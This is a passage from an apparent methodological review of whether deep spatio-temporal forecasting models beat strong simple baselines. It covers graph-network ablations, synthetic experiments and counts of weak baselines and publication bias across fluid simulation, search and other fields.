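The network changed the forecasts very little, typically by about 4%, which would turn a forecast of 10 trips into 9.6 or 10.4. The MAE fell from 1.068 to 1.064. In six of the nine runs, the network performed best within the first three passes through the training data.

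This suggests that the network had almost nothing left to learn from these inputs. But the penalty on corrections also makes small corrections more likely, and the short training period limited how much the network could learn.

Averaging the statistical forecast with that of the original LSTM helped more. The MAE fell by 3% to 1.036, and 87% of stations improved. The benefit was largest at busy stations:

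| Average pickups per hour | Statistical method | LSTM | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| 0.5–2 | 0.834 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| At least 2 | 1.493 | 1.525 | 1.449 |

Pang and colleagues point out that part of this gain may come from bias. The LSTM forecasts too few pickups overall, which can lower the MAE on such small counts, and the averaged forecasts still add up to only 86% of the actual total. Averaging lowered the RMSE, which does not favor low forecasts in this way, by only 0.9% compared with the statistical method. Reducing every statistical forecast by 10% would help test this explanation. If that alone lowered the MAE by 3%, the LSTM might have added no new information.

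The two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.85, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign that the methods learned much the same structure. But both sets of errors include the same random variation in the counts. If that variation made up 85% of each method's squared error, the correlation would be 0.85 even if the rest of their errors were unrelated. Random variation is large in these data. In the version with wider areas and 15-minute counts, Pang and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew the true average would have an error of about 24%, compared with 28.6% for their method. The correction experiment is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

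### Crossing the model with the data

To separate the effect of the model from that of its inputs, Pang and colleagues ran three networks with and without metro passenger counts. Three test periods and three seeds gave nine matched pairs per network. They also forecast the total for all stations, adding three other methods to that comparison. The table gives the MAE in pickups per hour, first without the metro counts and then with them.

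| Model | Per station | Reduction | Total for all stations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.001 → 0.988 | 1.3% | 75.0 → 60.6 | 19% |
| STGCN | 1.031 → 1.007 | 2.3% | 70.2 → 63.4 | 10% |
| MBC-GCN (metro–bike graph network) | 1.051 → 1.019 | 3.0% | 80.1 → 65.6 | 18% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | – | – | 79.1 → 52.0 | 34% |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | – | – | 85.7 → 77.2 | 10% |
| Ridge regression | – | – | 105.6 → 96.0 | 9% |

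Metro data lowered the error by 1–3% per station and by 9–34% for the total. With metro data, the three networks differed by only 3% per station, about as much as one network varied between runs.

Pang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the metro counts add to the bike data. A station's own history already contains its daily pattern, which the metro counts mostly repeat. The hard part of predicting the total was the overall level of activity, which collapsed during the COVID-19 wave, and metro traffic tracks that level directly. The recent-demand step halved their statistical method's error for the total, from 101 to 50, without metro data. They did not add metro data to the statistical method, so it is unclear whether the metro counts would still have helped.

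Pang and colleagues tuned the networks with metro data included and reused those settings when they left it out, which may exaggerate the benefit of the data. The nine runs also share three short test periods, so the small differences per station may not hold at other times.

This LSTM receives the readings of all 342 stations at once. Comparing it with the graph networks therefore tests only whether a map of nearby stations is a better way to use those readings, not whether data from other stations help.

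### Replacing the neighbours

To test the graph itself, researchers can remove it or replace it with a random one. Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026), in *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*, did both with a simple network. A GRU first processes each node's own history. A graph layer then mixes in the neighbours' results, and a learned gate α decides how much of the mixture to use:

result = (1 − α) × own history + α × neighbour mixture

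The forecasts cover unemployment in US states a month ahead, traffic speeds in the METR-LA dataset an hour ahead, and electricity demand in 52 grid regions 12 hours ahead. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the sum of the true values, averaged over three seeds.

| Neighbours used | Unemployment | METR-LA | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRU only) | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| State borders, roads or grid connections | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |
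| Same connections, randomly rewired | 1.26 | 7.56 | 5.36 |
| Random neighbours, same number per node | 1.27 | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| Five nodes with the most similar changes | 1.23 | 6.87 | 5.00 |

For electricity, the real grid lowered the error by 0.91 points and random neighbours lowered it by 0.87, so very little of the gain depends on which regions the grid connects. Random neighbours might help by revealing a trend that all nodes share. In the unemployment data, for instance, a single common pattern explains 93% of the variation. The extra layer and gate could also help by themselves. Testing a version with the same layer and gate, but with each node connected only to itself, would distinguish these explanations.

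On METR-LA, the road graph was no better than a rewired one, but the choice of neighbours still mattered. Maru and colleagues built the best graph from the training data. They took each detector's change from one step to the next, subtracted the average change across all detectors, and connected each detector to the five with the most similar results. This lowered the error by 11% compared with no graph. However, METR-LA has missing readings, and if they remain in the data as zeros, this graph may partly connect detectors that fail at the same time.

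The effect of a graph also depends on how the network uses it. On electricity, mixing in the neighbours before the GRU gave an error of 9.90%, and mixing them in afterwards without a gate gave 9.21%. Both errors are much higher than the 6.18% without a graph, but the version with a gate reached 5.27% using the same grid. A researcher who tested only one of these designs could conclude that the grid is harmful or that it is useful, depending on the design.

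### Removing the graph

Lyu and colleagues tried to find an epidemic model that benefits from a map of neighbouring regions. They gave the task to TusoAI, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites a model's code and keeps the changes that improve it. The agent started with a simple graph network and instructions to use the map. Over 24 hours, it tried more than 250 ways of representing the connections between regions and judged them only on the influenza data.

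The resulting model beat persistence on six of the benchmark's 11 datasets. On four of those six, the best published graph model had not beaten the single-region methods. When Lyu and colleagues removed all the graph operations, the model kept much of its improvement and did better on many datasets. In a further test on RSV hospital admissions, the version without a graph had an RMSE of 0.687, compared with 0.753 for the best published graph model and 0.988 for persistence.

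This is fairly strong evidence against using the map, because the agent had developed the rest of the model with the graph in place, which should have put the reduced version at a disadvantage. The reduced model still shares its parameters across regions, so it can learn from many regions at once without using one region's current values to forecast another's. The result covers only geographic borders, and data on travel between regions might be more useful. It also comes from a single search on one disease, and another search might have found a better use for the map.

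Traffic provides a counterexample. *Towards Scalable and Structured Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2025) tested its model on the LargeST traffic datasets. Removing the component that combines information within local groups of sensors raised the three error measures by up to 13.3%, 11.2% and 19.1%. Removing the component that connects different groups raised the error by up to 5.8%. These are the largest increases rather than typical ones, and a model designed around a component may do badly without it even if a different design would not need it. Still, the results fit the physical argument that nearby roads affect one another.

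### Differences between nodes

Simple methods may also do well because nodes behave differently from one another. A separate regression for each node can fit these differences, which is hard for a network that shares all its weights.

Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* by adding node-specific parts to a graph network. The MAEs in the table are averages over five runs, and the weight counts are for PEMS-BAY.

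| Version | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | 3.35 | 1.72 | 47,100 |
| Separate output layer for each node | 3.09 | 1.58 | 300,000 |
| Learned label for each node | 3.07 | 1.58 | 61,600 |
| Separate recurrent network for each node | 3.69 | 1.91 | 11,000,000 |

Adding a short learned label for each node, similar to those in STID, lowered the error by 8% on both datasets with only 31% more weights. Completely separate networks for each node did worse than the shared network, but they also receive no information from neighbouring nodes, so their higher error may not come only from giving up shared weights.

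Martin and colleagues measured how much nodes differ in each dataset by dividing the spread of the temporal correlations across nodes by their typical size (the root mean square). If two nodes have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 at some lag, the spread is 0.1, the root mean square is 0.81, and the ratio is 0.12. The ratio is below 0.1 for five of the six traffic datasets and 0.22 for the sixth, METR-LA. It is 0.27 for the Chickenpox changes, 0.41 for WikiMaths and 0.80 for the PedalMe changes, although the PedalMe figure probably reflects noise in a very short recording.

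This fits the finding that graph networks lead most clearly on traffic, where one set of weights can suit most detectors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because METR-LA has the largest differences between nodes of the six traffic datasets, yet the Fourier regression trails Graph WaveNet by 24% there and by only 17% on PEMS04, where the nodes are much more alike. The datasets also differ in length, noise and subject, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of node differences.

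### Artificial data with known effects

Martin and colleagues therefore generated data in which they could change one property at a time. Each value depends on the node's own previous value, on its neighbours' values p steps earlier, and on random noise:

Xᵢ(t) = aᵢ Xᵢ(t−1) + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Xⱼ(t−p) + εᵢ(t)

There are 50 nodes with three neighbours each, and 500 time steps. The coefficient aᵢ sets how strongly node i depends on its own past, λ sets the overall strength of the neighbours' influence, and the weights wᵢⱼ divide that influence among them. In three sets of experiments, the researchers varied:

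- **The differences between nodes.** At the lowest setting, aᵢ ranges from about 0.38 to 0.62, and at the highest from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **The balance between neighbours.** The weights range from equal thirds to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.
- **The delay p.** The neighbours' influence arrives after one to ten steps.

Because the researchers know the process, they can calculate the most that neighbours could possibly add. This is the difference between the error of the best linear forecast from a node's own last 12 values and the error that remains when the forecaster knows everything except the noise. They score each network by the share of this difference that it gains over ARIMA:

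score = 100 × (ARIMA's error − network's error) / (best own-past error − noise)

Suppose noise contributes 0.010 to the mean squared error, the best forecast from a node's own past has an error of 0.014, and ARIMA has an error of 0.0145. A network with an error of 0.0115 improves on ARIMA by 0.003. Dividing that by 0.004, the gap between the best own-past error and the noise, gives a score of 75%. ARIMA always scores zero, and a negative score means the network did worse than ARIMA. Scores can exceed 100% because ARIMA's error is slightly higher than the best own-past error.

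The table gives average scores over the ten settings in each set of experiments. Martin and colleagues tuned every network separately on each dataset, trying up to 24 configurations, and averaged the results of three seeds.

| Network | Node differences | Unequal neighbours | Longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GConvGRU | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| DCRNN | 75% | 66% | 82% |
| T-GCN | 61% | 72% | −133% |
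| T-GCN with two extra numbers per node | 90% | 75% | −134% |
| T-GCN with separate weights for own readings | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| AGCRN | −6% | −2% | −21% |

Most graph networks beat ARIMA when the neighbours' influence arrived after one step. Their lead tended to shrink as the nodes differed more from one another or the neighbours became more unequal. In the experiments on node differences, T-GCN's score fell as low as 32%. Adding two numbers for each node raised its lowest score to 80%, which supports the explanation that shared weights caused the drop. The same change helped little when the neighbours were unequal.

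AGCRN performed about the same as ARIMA or worse throughout. It learns its own graph instead of using the one supplied, which is probably difficult with only 338 training examples.

With longer delays, T-GCN and three similar networks did far worse than ARIMA, with average scores between −123% and −139%. These networks mix a node's own reading with its neighbours' readings before applying a single set of weights. If a node depends on its own value one step ago and its neighbours' values five steps ago, the network has to weight the two differently at each step, which the mixing prevents. Giving T-GCN separate weights for the node's own readings added only 96 parameters at a typical size and raised its average score from −133% to 84%. A graph network can therefore do worse than ARIMA even when it has the correct graph and the neighbours carry useful information.

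The printed settings appear to be incomplete. The paper gives an average aᵢ of 0.5, λ = 0.7 and neighbour weights that add up to 1. If all nodes had the same value, that value would grow without limit, by about 20% at every step, but the calculation of the best possible error requires a stable process. The text mentions another coefficient for the neighbours' influence that is missing from the equation, which may explain the discrepancy. The networks' relative scores may still be sound, but other researchers would need the missing detail to reproduce the data.

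The artificial data also differ from real traffic in ways that help both ARIMA and the graph networks. The process is completely linear, which suits ARIMA and gives neural networks no nonlinear patterns to learn. The graph networks benefit because neighbours have a strong influence and most of the networks receive the true graph, neither of which is guaranteed in real datasets. The experiments show which conditions can make a graph network fail, but they do not measure how often those conditions occur in practice.

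## How common weak baselines are

Researchers quote three different figures when they discuss this problem:

- the share of papers that include no naive baseline
- the share of papers whose baseline is weak
- the share of models that lose to a simple method when someone reruns the comparison

The three counts can differ widely within the same set of papers. A paper that leaves out persistence may still compare its model with a well-tuned regression, and a model tested only against a weak baseline may also beat a strong one. The best counts come from neighbouring fields, because the samples of papers on spatio-temporal forecasting are small.

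### Papers without a naive baseline

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed papers from the 2017 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. They screened 679 abstracts and assessed 121 papers that proposed a method for predicting an outcome from tables of data. Only 11 of these papers (9%) reported an "uninformed" baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. About 55% compared their method with a recognised state-of-the-art one. Only four (3%) formally tested whether the difference between methods could be due to chance.

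Király and colleagues argue that, without an uninformed baseline, a new method and all its rivals could be worse than guessing. This is possible in principle, but readers can often work out how well guessing would do. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a method with 95% accuracy is clearly better. The omission matters more in forecasting, because readers can't tell from an RMSE of 4 mph how well persistence would have done on the same roads. But the review excluded time series, so the 91% figure does not describe forecasting papers.

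The count also depends on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third joined if they disagreed. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a paper had an uninformed baseline was 0.70 for two of the three pairs of reviewers but 0.14 for the third pair. Agreement was also often poor on whether a baseline was state of the art, because the field had no settled definition of the term.

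DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that predict people's mood or stress from phones and other sensors. The natural naive forecast is each person's own average, which resembles the historical average of a road detector. About 77% of the studies did not report this baseline. Roughly half reported a population baseline, which makes the same guess for everyone. It is much easier to beat because people differ more from one another than each person varies from day to day.

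DeMasi and colleagues also trained their own models on two public datasets, using location data from phones. When predicting whether a student was stressed on a given day, the model was wrong 29.1% of the time, and a personal baseline that always guessed the student's most common answer was wrong 29.2% of the time. The model was not significantly better than the personal baseline in any of their six tests. The datasets had only 15 and 31 people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

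Both reviews are old, and habits may have changed since. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) still calls leaving out the persistence baseline a recurring practice in deep learning for finance, but it gives no count.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The most detailed count of weak baselines comes from McGreivy and Hakim, who studied neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and compute the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers train networks to produce the answer faster and usually report how many times faster the networks are than a standard solver.

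McGreivy and Hakim require two things of a fair comparison:

1. **Equal accuracy or equal runtime.** If the network is less accurate than the solver, the researchers must make the solver's grid coarser until the errors match. Otherwise, a solver on a coarse grid would count as "faster" than the same solver on a fine one.
2. **An efficient numerical method.** The standard solver must be a good choice for the equation, since some methods are orders of magnitude slower than others.

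The published speed comparison for the Fourier neural operator, a well-known network, broke the first rule. It reported 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a standard solver, but the solver ran on a 256 × 256 grid while the network worked with data reduced to 64 × 64. When McGreivy and Hakim used a solver of matching accuracy, the network was about seven times faster, not hundreds.

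McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed the network was better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline and 14 (18%) a strong one, and they were unsure about the other two. Of the 60 with weak baselines, 25 used an inefficient numerical method, and the other 35 broke only the rule on equal accuracy or runtime.

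They then reran the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven the baseline beat the network. Here are six of the ten:

| Network or problem | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned correction to a flow solver | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
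| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned discretisation, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Learned solver, Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The developers of the learned correction later repeated their comparison using a more efficient solver, and they too found it faster than a similar network.

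The share of 7 in 10 does not apply to the whole field. The ten articles McGreivy and Hakim picked were mostly highly cited ones on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, and all ten came from the 60 they rated as having weak baselines. They picked none of the 14 articles with strong baselines, whose networks had already done well in a fair comparison. Standard solvers are also especially fast on simple problems, so networks may do better on complicated ones.

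The 79% figure is more representative because McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every relevant article. They started from researchers they knew and from articles citing two key papers, so they probably missed some obscure work. When they could not tell whether an article had broken a rule, they usually assumed it had not, which would make the count too low. McGreivy personally rated every article, and a stricter or more lenient rater might have reached a different total.

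McGreivy and Hakim also emailed the researchers behind every article to ask about possible mistakes. Of the 15 replies, which covered 23 articles, seven agreed with the ratings, six disagreed and two added information. As a result, McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in their list of 76 articles and one rerun. Some entries that drew no reply may also contain mistakes.

### Counts in structural design and graph learning

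Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, applied similar rules to software that designs stiff or heat-conducting structures. In a random sample of articles, 28 claimed that a network was faster than a conventional program. Two language models rated each article, and a third settled disagreements. Eight of the 28 comparisons (29%, 95% confidence interval 13–49%) were rated weak, all because the designs being compared were not of equal quality.

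Yang and Wang then reviewed the ratings themselves and counted 11 weak comparisons (39%). Including partial failures and missing evidence raises the total to 24 of 28 (86%). The two language models agreed only modestly on design quality (kappa 0.35) and on the efficiency of the conventional program (kappa 0.28). Because the ratings depend so much on judgement, the gap between 29% here and 79% in fluid simulation cannot show that one field is more careful than the other.

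Reading articles also misses some weak baselines. The models found no article with a demonstrably inefficient program, but 15 of the 28 gave too little information to judge. Rerunning the software can reveal what the articles leave out. For one network, the published times implied that it was 134 times faster than the conventional program. It was 79 times faster on Yang and Wang's computer, 19 times faster after they made the conventional program more efficient, and at most 3.5 times faster once they stopped that program as soon as its design was as good as the network's. They chose the rule for deciding when the designs were equally good after seeing the runs. Under the rule they had fixed in advance, the network was 1.7 times faster.

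In their other reruns, a second network they studied in depth was slower than the conventional program at equal quality. Of six further networks, two kept their advantage, one kept part of it, one lost it, and the other two could not be compared fairly.

A third count covers graph learning, where neural networks predict properties of things such as molecules and web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the baseline scores in each paper with scores already published for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline score was significantly worse than an earlier published score. The rate was lower for a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best scores.

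This percentage partly reflects how many scores each paper contains. If a paper lists 20 baseline scores and each has an independent 5% chance of being too low, the chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. On any one dataset, at most 29.6% of individual scores were too low. Some of these may only look low because the best earlier score came from a lucky run or a slightly different protocol. But the comparison also misses baselines that every paper has tuned badly and simple methods that nobody has tried.

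### Unreported negative results

If researchers mostly publish successes, weak baselines will be more common in published papers than in research projects overall, even if nobody chooses a weak baseline on purpose. Suppose researchers carry out 100 projects, half with a weak baseline and half with a strong one. Their new models beat 90% of the weak baselines and 30% of the strong ones, and they publish only the wins. That produces 45 papers with weak baselines and 15 with strong ones, so 75% of the papers have a weak baseline, compared with 50% of the projects.

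McGreivy and Hakim give evidence that articles on neural networks for fluid simulation favor positive results. Among articles citing a prominent paper in the field, 232 had abstracts that mentioned results. Of these, 220 (95%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. In their main review, only 4 of the 82 articles reported that the network did worse than the standard solver. Three articles used a weaker baseline for the result in the abstract than for the one in the main text.

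They also compared the 76 articles claiming that a network was faster with 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, which experts know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts mentioned the speed comparison. In the second, only 8% of the abstracts did, and only 12% of the articles mentioned it anywhere.

The contrast between 80% and 8% partly reflects how McGreivy and Hakim chose the articles. Articles in the first group had to report a speed comparison, but those in the second did not have to. Including articles that measured only a network's accuracy would make the first group fairer and lower its percentage. The 12% is still informative, since all 60 research teams had used a standard solver to generate data and must have noticed how long it took. But some may have left out the comparison because every reader already knew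 the result.

Other fields have similarly few negative results. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own method was best overall. The exception was also the only study with a plan registered in advance. A single study proves little, but it fits the idea that researchers make favourable choices after they see their results.

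*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), on methods for choosing the most useful inputs to a model, reports that new methods nearly always win, but win less often when a paper includes more baselines or datasets. Some of this decline would occur even if all methods were equally good, because a new one would then come first half the time against one baseline and a tenth of the time against nine. Beating two baselines is therefore much weaker evidence for a method than beating twenty.

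Publication bias can also work in the opposite direction, making published reruns understate how well deep learning performs. A paper showing that simple methods beat famous networks is more interesting than one confirming the networks' published lead, so researchers may be less likely to write up a confirmation.

### Models that lose to a simple method

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent count of direct comparisons. The researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers that proposed deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, an AI model, Claude Opus 5, built a baseline in a single script with a time limit of 30 minutes, without a graphics card or any pretrained model. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

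They measured each baseline's strength by how much of the published improvement over a trivial guess it achieved:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep model's score − trivial score)

A baseline's strength is its improvement over guessing, as a percentage of the deep model's improvement over guessing. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the deep model 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is 38/40 = 95%. The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The baseline matched or beat the deep model on 12 tasks. It achieved less than half of the deep model's improvement on six tasks, all of which used raw data such as DNA sequences or the positions of atoms.

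The count of 12 could be too high or too low. Ellington and colleagues used the published scores of the deep models instead of rerunning them, and the rebuilt tasks may differ slightly from the originals. The AI may also have seen the papers or datasets in its training. Many of its baselines were not very simple. About 30% of the successful scripts used PyTorch, a neural-network library, and more than half used boosted decision trees. Linear regression alone would probably have won fewer than 12. The count could also be too low, because 23 of the 180 attempts produced no usable forecast and more time might have improved some of the rest. On nine tasks, four of which were among the 36, mean strength rose from 88% to 96% when the AI was allowed five hours, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

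The sample is biased because it includes only papers with public data. Earlier studies that retested models in other fields were also selective. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could test only the seven recommender networks they managed to reproduce, six of which often performed worse than simple methods. Wolfrath and colleagues chose five recent, well-cited medical papers with accessible data and retested the models from four.

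One of those four shows how the result can depend on the test data. The paper proposed a transformer for detecting heart disease, and its developers used data on 303 Cleveland patients, 80% of them for training. On held-out Cleveland patients, Wolfrath and colleagues' version of the transformer was right 90% of the time and a logistic regression 87%. On patients from other hospitals, the transformer was right 70% of the time and the regression 74%, so a count of models that lose to a simple method could reasonably include or exclude this one.

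### The evidence for spatio-temporal forecasting

*Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting*, by Manibardo, Laña and Del Ser (2020), is the closest thing to a systematic review of this field. They examined about 150 papers from 2015 to 2020 that used deep learning for short-term traffic forecasts. They write that "a few" included a naive baseline, but give no number. Some papers compared a new network only with simpler networks. Others included statistical methods but, according to the review, did not always compare them fairly.

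Only 17.6% of the reviewed papers forecast several steps ahead for a whole road network, which is now the standard task. The review also ends before many of today's graph networks appeared. It supports the view that naive baselines were once rare in traffic forecasting, but it does not give a current percentage or a count of weak baselines.

The reruns cover far fewer papers. Rodrigues tested models from eight publications on nine datasets, and HA+LR won every comparison on three of the datasets. If these were a random sample of nine, the true share of such clear wins could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. This range is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) recommends for small samples. It contains every true share p that could plausibly have produced the result:

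- At the lower end, three or more wins in nine would be very unlikely. With p = 7.5%, the chance is 2.5%.
- At the upper end, three or fewer wins would be very unlikely. With p = 70%, the chance is 0.3⁹ + 9 × 0.7 × 0.3⁸ + 36 × 0.7² × 0.3⁷ + 84 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁶, which is also about 2.5%.

The same calculation shows how much the width depends on the size of the sample:

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
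|---|---|---|
| HA+LR wins everything, 3 of 9 datasets | 33% | 7–70% |
| The same, without the near-tie on Citi Bike, 2 of 9 | 22% | 3–60% |
| Stronger solver beats the network, 7 of 10 reruns | 70% | 35–93% |
| AI-built baseline matches or beats the deep model, 12 of 36 tasks | 33% | 19–51% |
| An imaginary sample, 30 of 90 datasets | 33% | 24–44% |

The intervals account only for random sampling error. Rodrigues did not choose his datasets at random, and they are not fully independent, since two of them come from the same publication and test the same network. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the 7–70% interval.

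His selection may be biased, but the direction is unclear. He included datasets on which HA+LR clearly lost, which suggests that he did not simply pick favourable cases. A better simple method than HA+LR might also have won more often. But newer networks have lower errors than several of those he tested, so HA+LR would probably win less often against current models.

Adding the later studies does not solve the problem. Martin and colleagues chose their nine datasets because they are standard benchmarks, and six of these record road traffic, where graph networks do well. Patel tested one published network on one kind of data. The epidemic and bike-sharing comparisons use different error measures and different simple methods. An average across all these studies would mostly reflect how many datasets of each kind the researchers included.

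Few transport papers share the code and data needed for a larger rerun. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,724 articles published in a leading group of transport journals from 2019 to 2024. About 5% of the quantitative papers shared their code, 4% shared their data and 3% shared both. Sharing is more common at machine-learning conferences, where many forecasting models appear, but nobody outside the original teams could rerun most of the papers in a random sample of transport research.

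If researchers who share their code are also more careful with baselines, rerunning published models makes the field look better than it is. But critics may choose a few famous older models because their code is easy to get, which would make the field look worse, since newer work has already overtaken those models. Ji and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers that shared code and data and those that did not, but citation counts are weak evidence of a baseline's quality. Researchers could read a random sample of papers without needing any code, and at least establish how many include a historical average and how much past data it uses.

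## What strong simple baselines imply for claims of progress

When a simple method matches a published deep model, it is tempting to conclude that the field has not progressed. That conclusion needs more than the match itself. It also needs these four things to be true:

- The test set measures what users need.
- The average error does not hide rare events in which the deep model is much better.
- Better forecasts were possible. If both methods are already close to the limit, a tie means that the task is nearly finished, not that the research failed.
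- The comparison included the best current models.

### What an improvement of 0.5 is worth

Rodrigues asks whether lowering the MAE of speed forecasts by 0.5 makes enough difference to traffic management to justify a model that takes hours to train and days to tune. He leaves the question open. As a rough check, suppose traffic is moving at 50 mph, so a ten-mile trip takes 12 minutes. A forecast that is 4 mph too low predicts 13.04 minutes, and one that is 3.5 mph too low predicts 12.90 minutes. The difference is about eight seconds, which would hardly change anyone's route.

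The same average gain could also come from a few large improvements, and MAE cannot distinguish the two cases. If two models make equally large errors 98% of the time and one is 25 mph closer in the other 2%, their MAEs again differ by 0.5 mph. Suppose those are the times when a crash has slowed the road to 30 mph. The trip then takes 20 minutes, but a model that still predicts 55 mph gives a travel time of 11 minutes. That nine-minute error is large enough for a driver to choose another route.

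Rodrigues therefore wants researchers to concentrate on abnormal conditions, such as incidents, special events and extreme weather, when the transport system is under most strain. He also wants them to move from MAE and RMSE towards measures such as hours spent in traffic, CO₂ emissions and quality of service. He argues that if a forecast feeds into another task, researchers should measure how much it improves that task.

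He did not try any of this, and it would be expensive. Someone would have to label the incidents, and a test period of twelve days may contain only a few serious ones. Measuring hours spent in traffic requires a simulation or a field trial. It is also unclear whether deep models would do better than simple baselines. In the epidemic benchmark, most of them did worse than persistence even during outbreaks.

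Bahi judges that organisations seldom deploy the graph networks that top public leaderboards. This judgement is qualitative and not based on a count, and cost or reliability could explain the organisations' choices as well as accuracy could.

A flawed test set can also make a simple method look too good. Touché 2020 tests how well search engines find arguments about a question. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, beat every neural model on it. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) removed very short documents from the collection and added human judgements for unjudged results. The neural models' scores rose by up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

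Search tests usually count an unjudged result as irrelevant, so judging it corrects a measurement error. But removing the short documents hides a weakness, because many of the neural models ranked short, poor arguments too highly. That weakness is a good reason to prefer BM25 for searching a collection full of one-line arguments.

### Is there anything left to predict?

For a few tasks, researchers can estimate how much forecasts could improve. For the 15-minute bike counts in Shanghai, the estimated minimum error is 24%, so a model could reduce the statistical method's 28.6% error by at most about 16%. A network that only ties with that method may not have learned much, but it also had little room to do better.

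No comparable estimate exists for road traffic. The deep models' lower errors show that the simple methods miss something, but how much further errors could fall is unknown. Researchers often learn how much improvement was possible only when a new method achieves it, as happened in document search.

### Gains that did not add up

This argument has the longest record in document search. A search system ranks documents by how well they match a query. In the TREC evaluations, many research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries, and the organisers record the scores, so later researchers can compare a new method with systems from years earlier.

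*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results on TREC data published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, but the study found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. The baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original system. A companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, makes the stronger claim that there was no overall gain.

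Dozens of reported improvements can add up to almost no progress. If five successive papers each report a 5% lower error, together they should lower the error by 23% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but only if each paper measured its gain against the best earlier method, properly run, under the same protocol.

| What the five papers compared with | Reported gain per paper | Real gain after five papers |
|---|---|---|
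| The previous model, run as well as possible | 5% | 23% |
| The previous model, with an error 3% too high | 5% | 10% |
| The previous model, with an error 5.3% too high | 5% | 0% |
| The same old baseline every time | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, each new model's error is actually 0.95 × 1.03 ≈ 0.98 times its predecessor's, so more than half of every reported gain comes from the predecessor's 3% handicap. That handicap is small compared with the differences between published runs of the same traffic network.

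Gains can also overlap. On PEMS04, adding the time of day to an AR(12) lowers its MAE of 27.79 vehicles by 21%, and replacing the AR(12) with Graph WaveNet lowers it by 32%. When Martin and colleagues combined the regression with the network, the MAE was 18.46. It would have been about 14.9 if the two gains were independent. Graph WaveNet already uses the time of day, so it already captures most of the regression's gain.

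### Checking the 2009 result

*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) directly tested whether gains over weak baselines carry over to strong ones. The researchers studied diversification, which reorders search results to cover different meanings of a query, so that the first page for "jaguar", for example, includes both the animal and the car. They applied nine versions of the technique to 71 sets of results that TREC participants had submitted.

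One of the best versions significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest sets of results but only one of the ten strongest. Another made eight of the ten strongest significantly worse. To check whether the strongest sets were already too diverse to improve, Kharazmi and colleagues also computed the best possible reordering. It scored 24% higher on average than the techniques did, for weak and strong sets alike, so even the strongest sets could have been improved.

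They also warn against reading too much into the 2009 study. Its graphs mix experiments that used short queries with others that used long descriptions of what the user wanted, and the best TREC score shown often came from the long descriptions. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only the short queries, they found that published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and that most published methods had beaten it on two collections. The claim of "no progress in a decade" was therefore too strong, although baselines were often weak.

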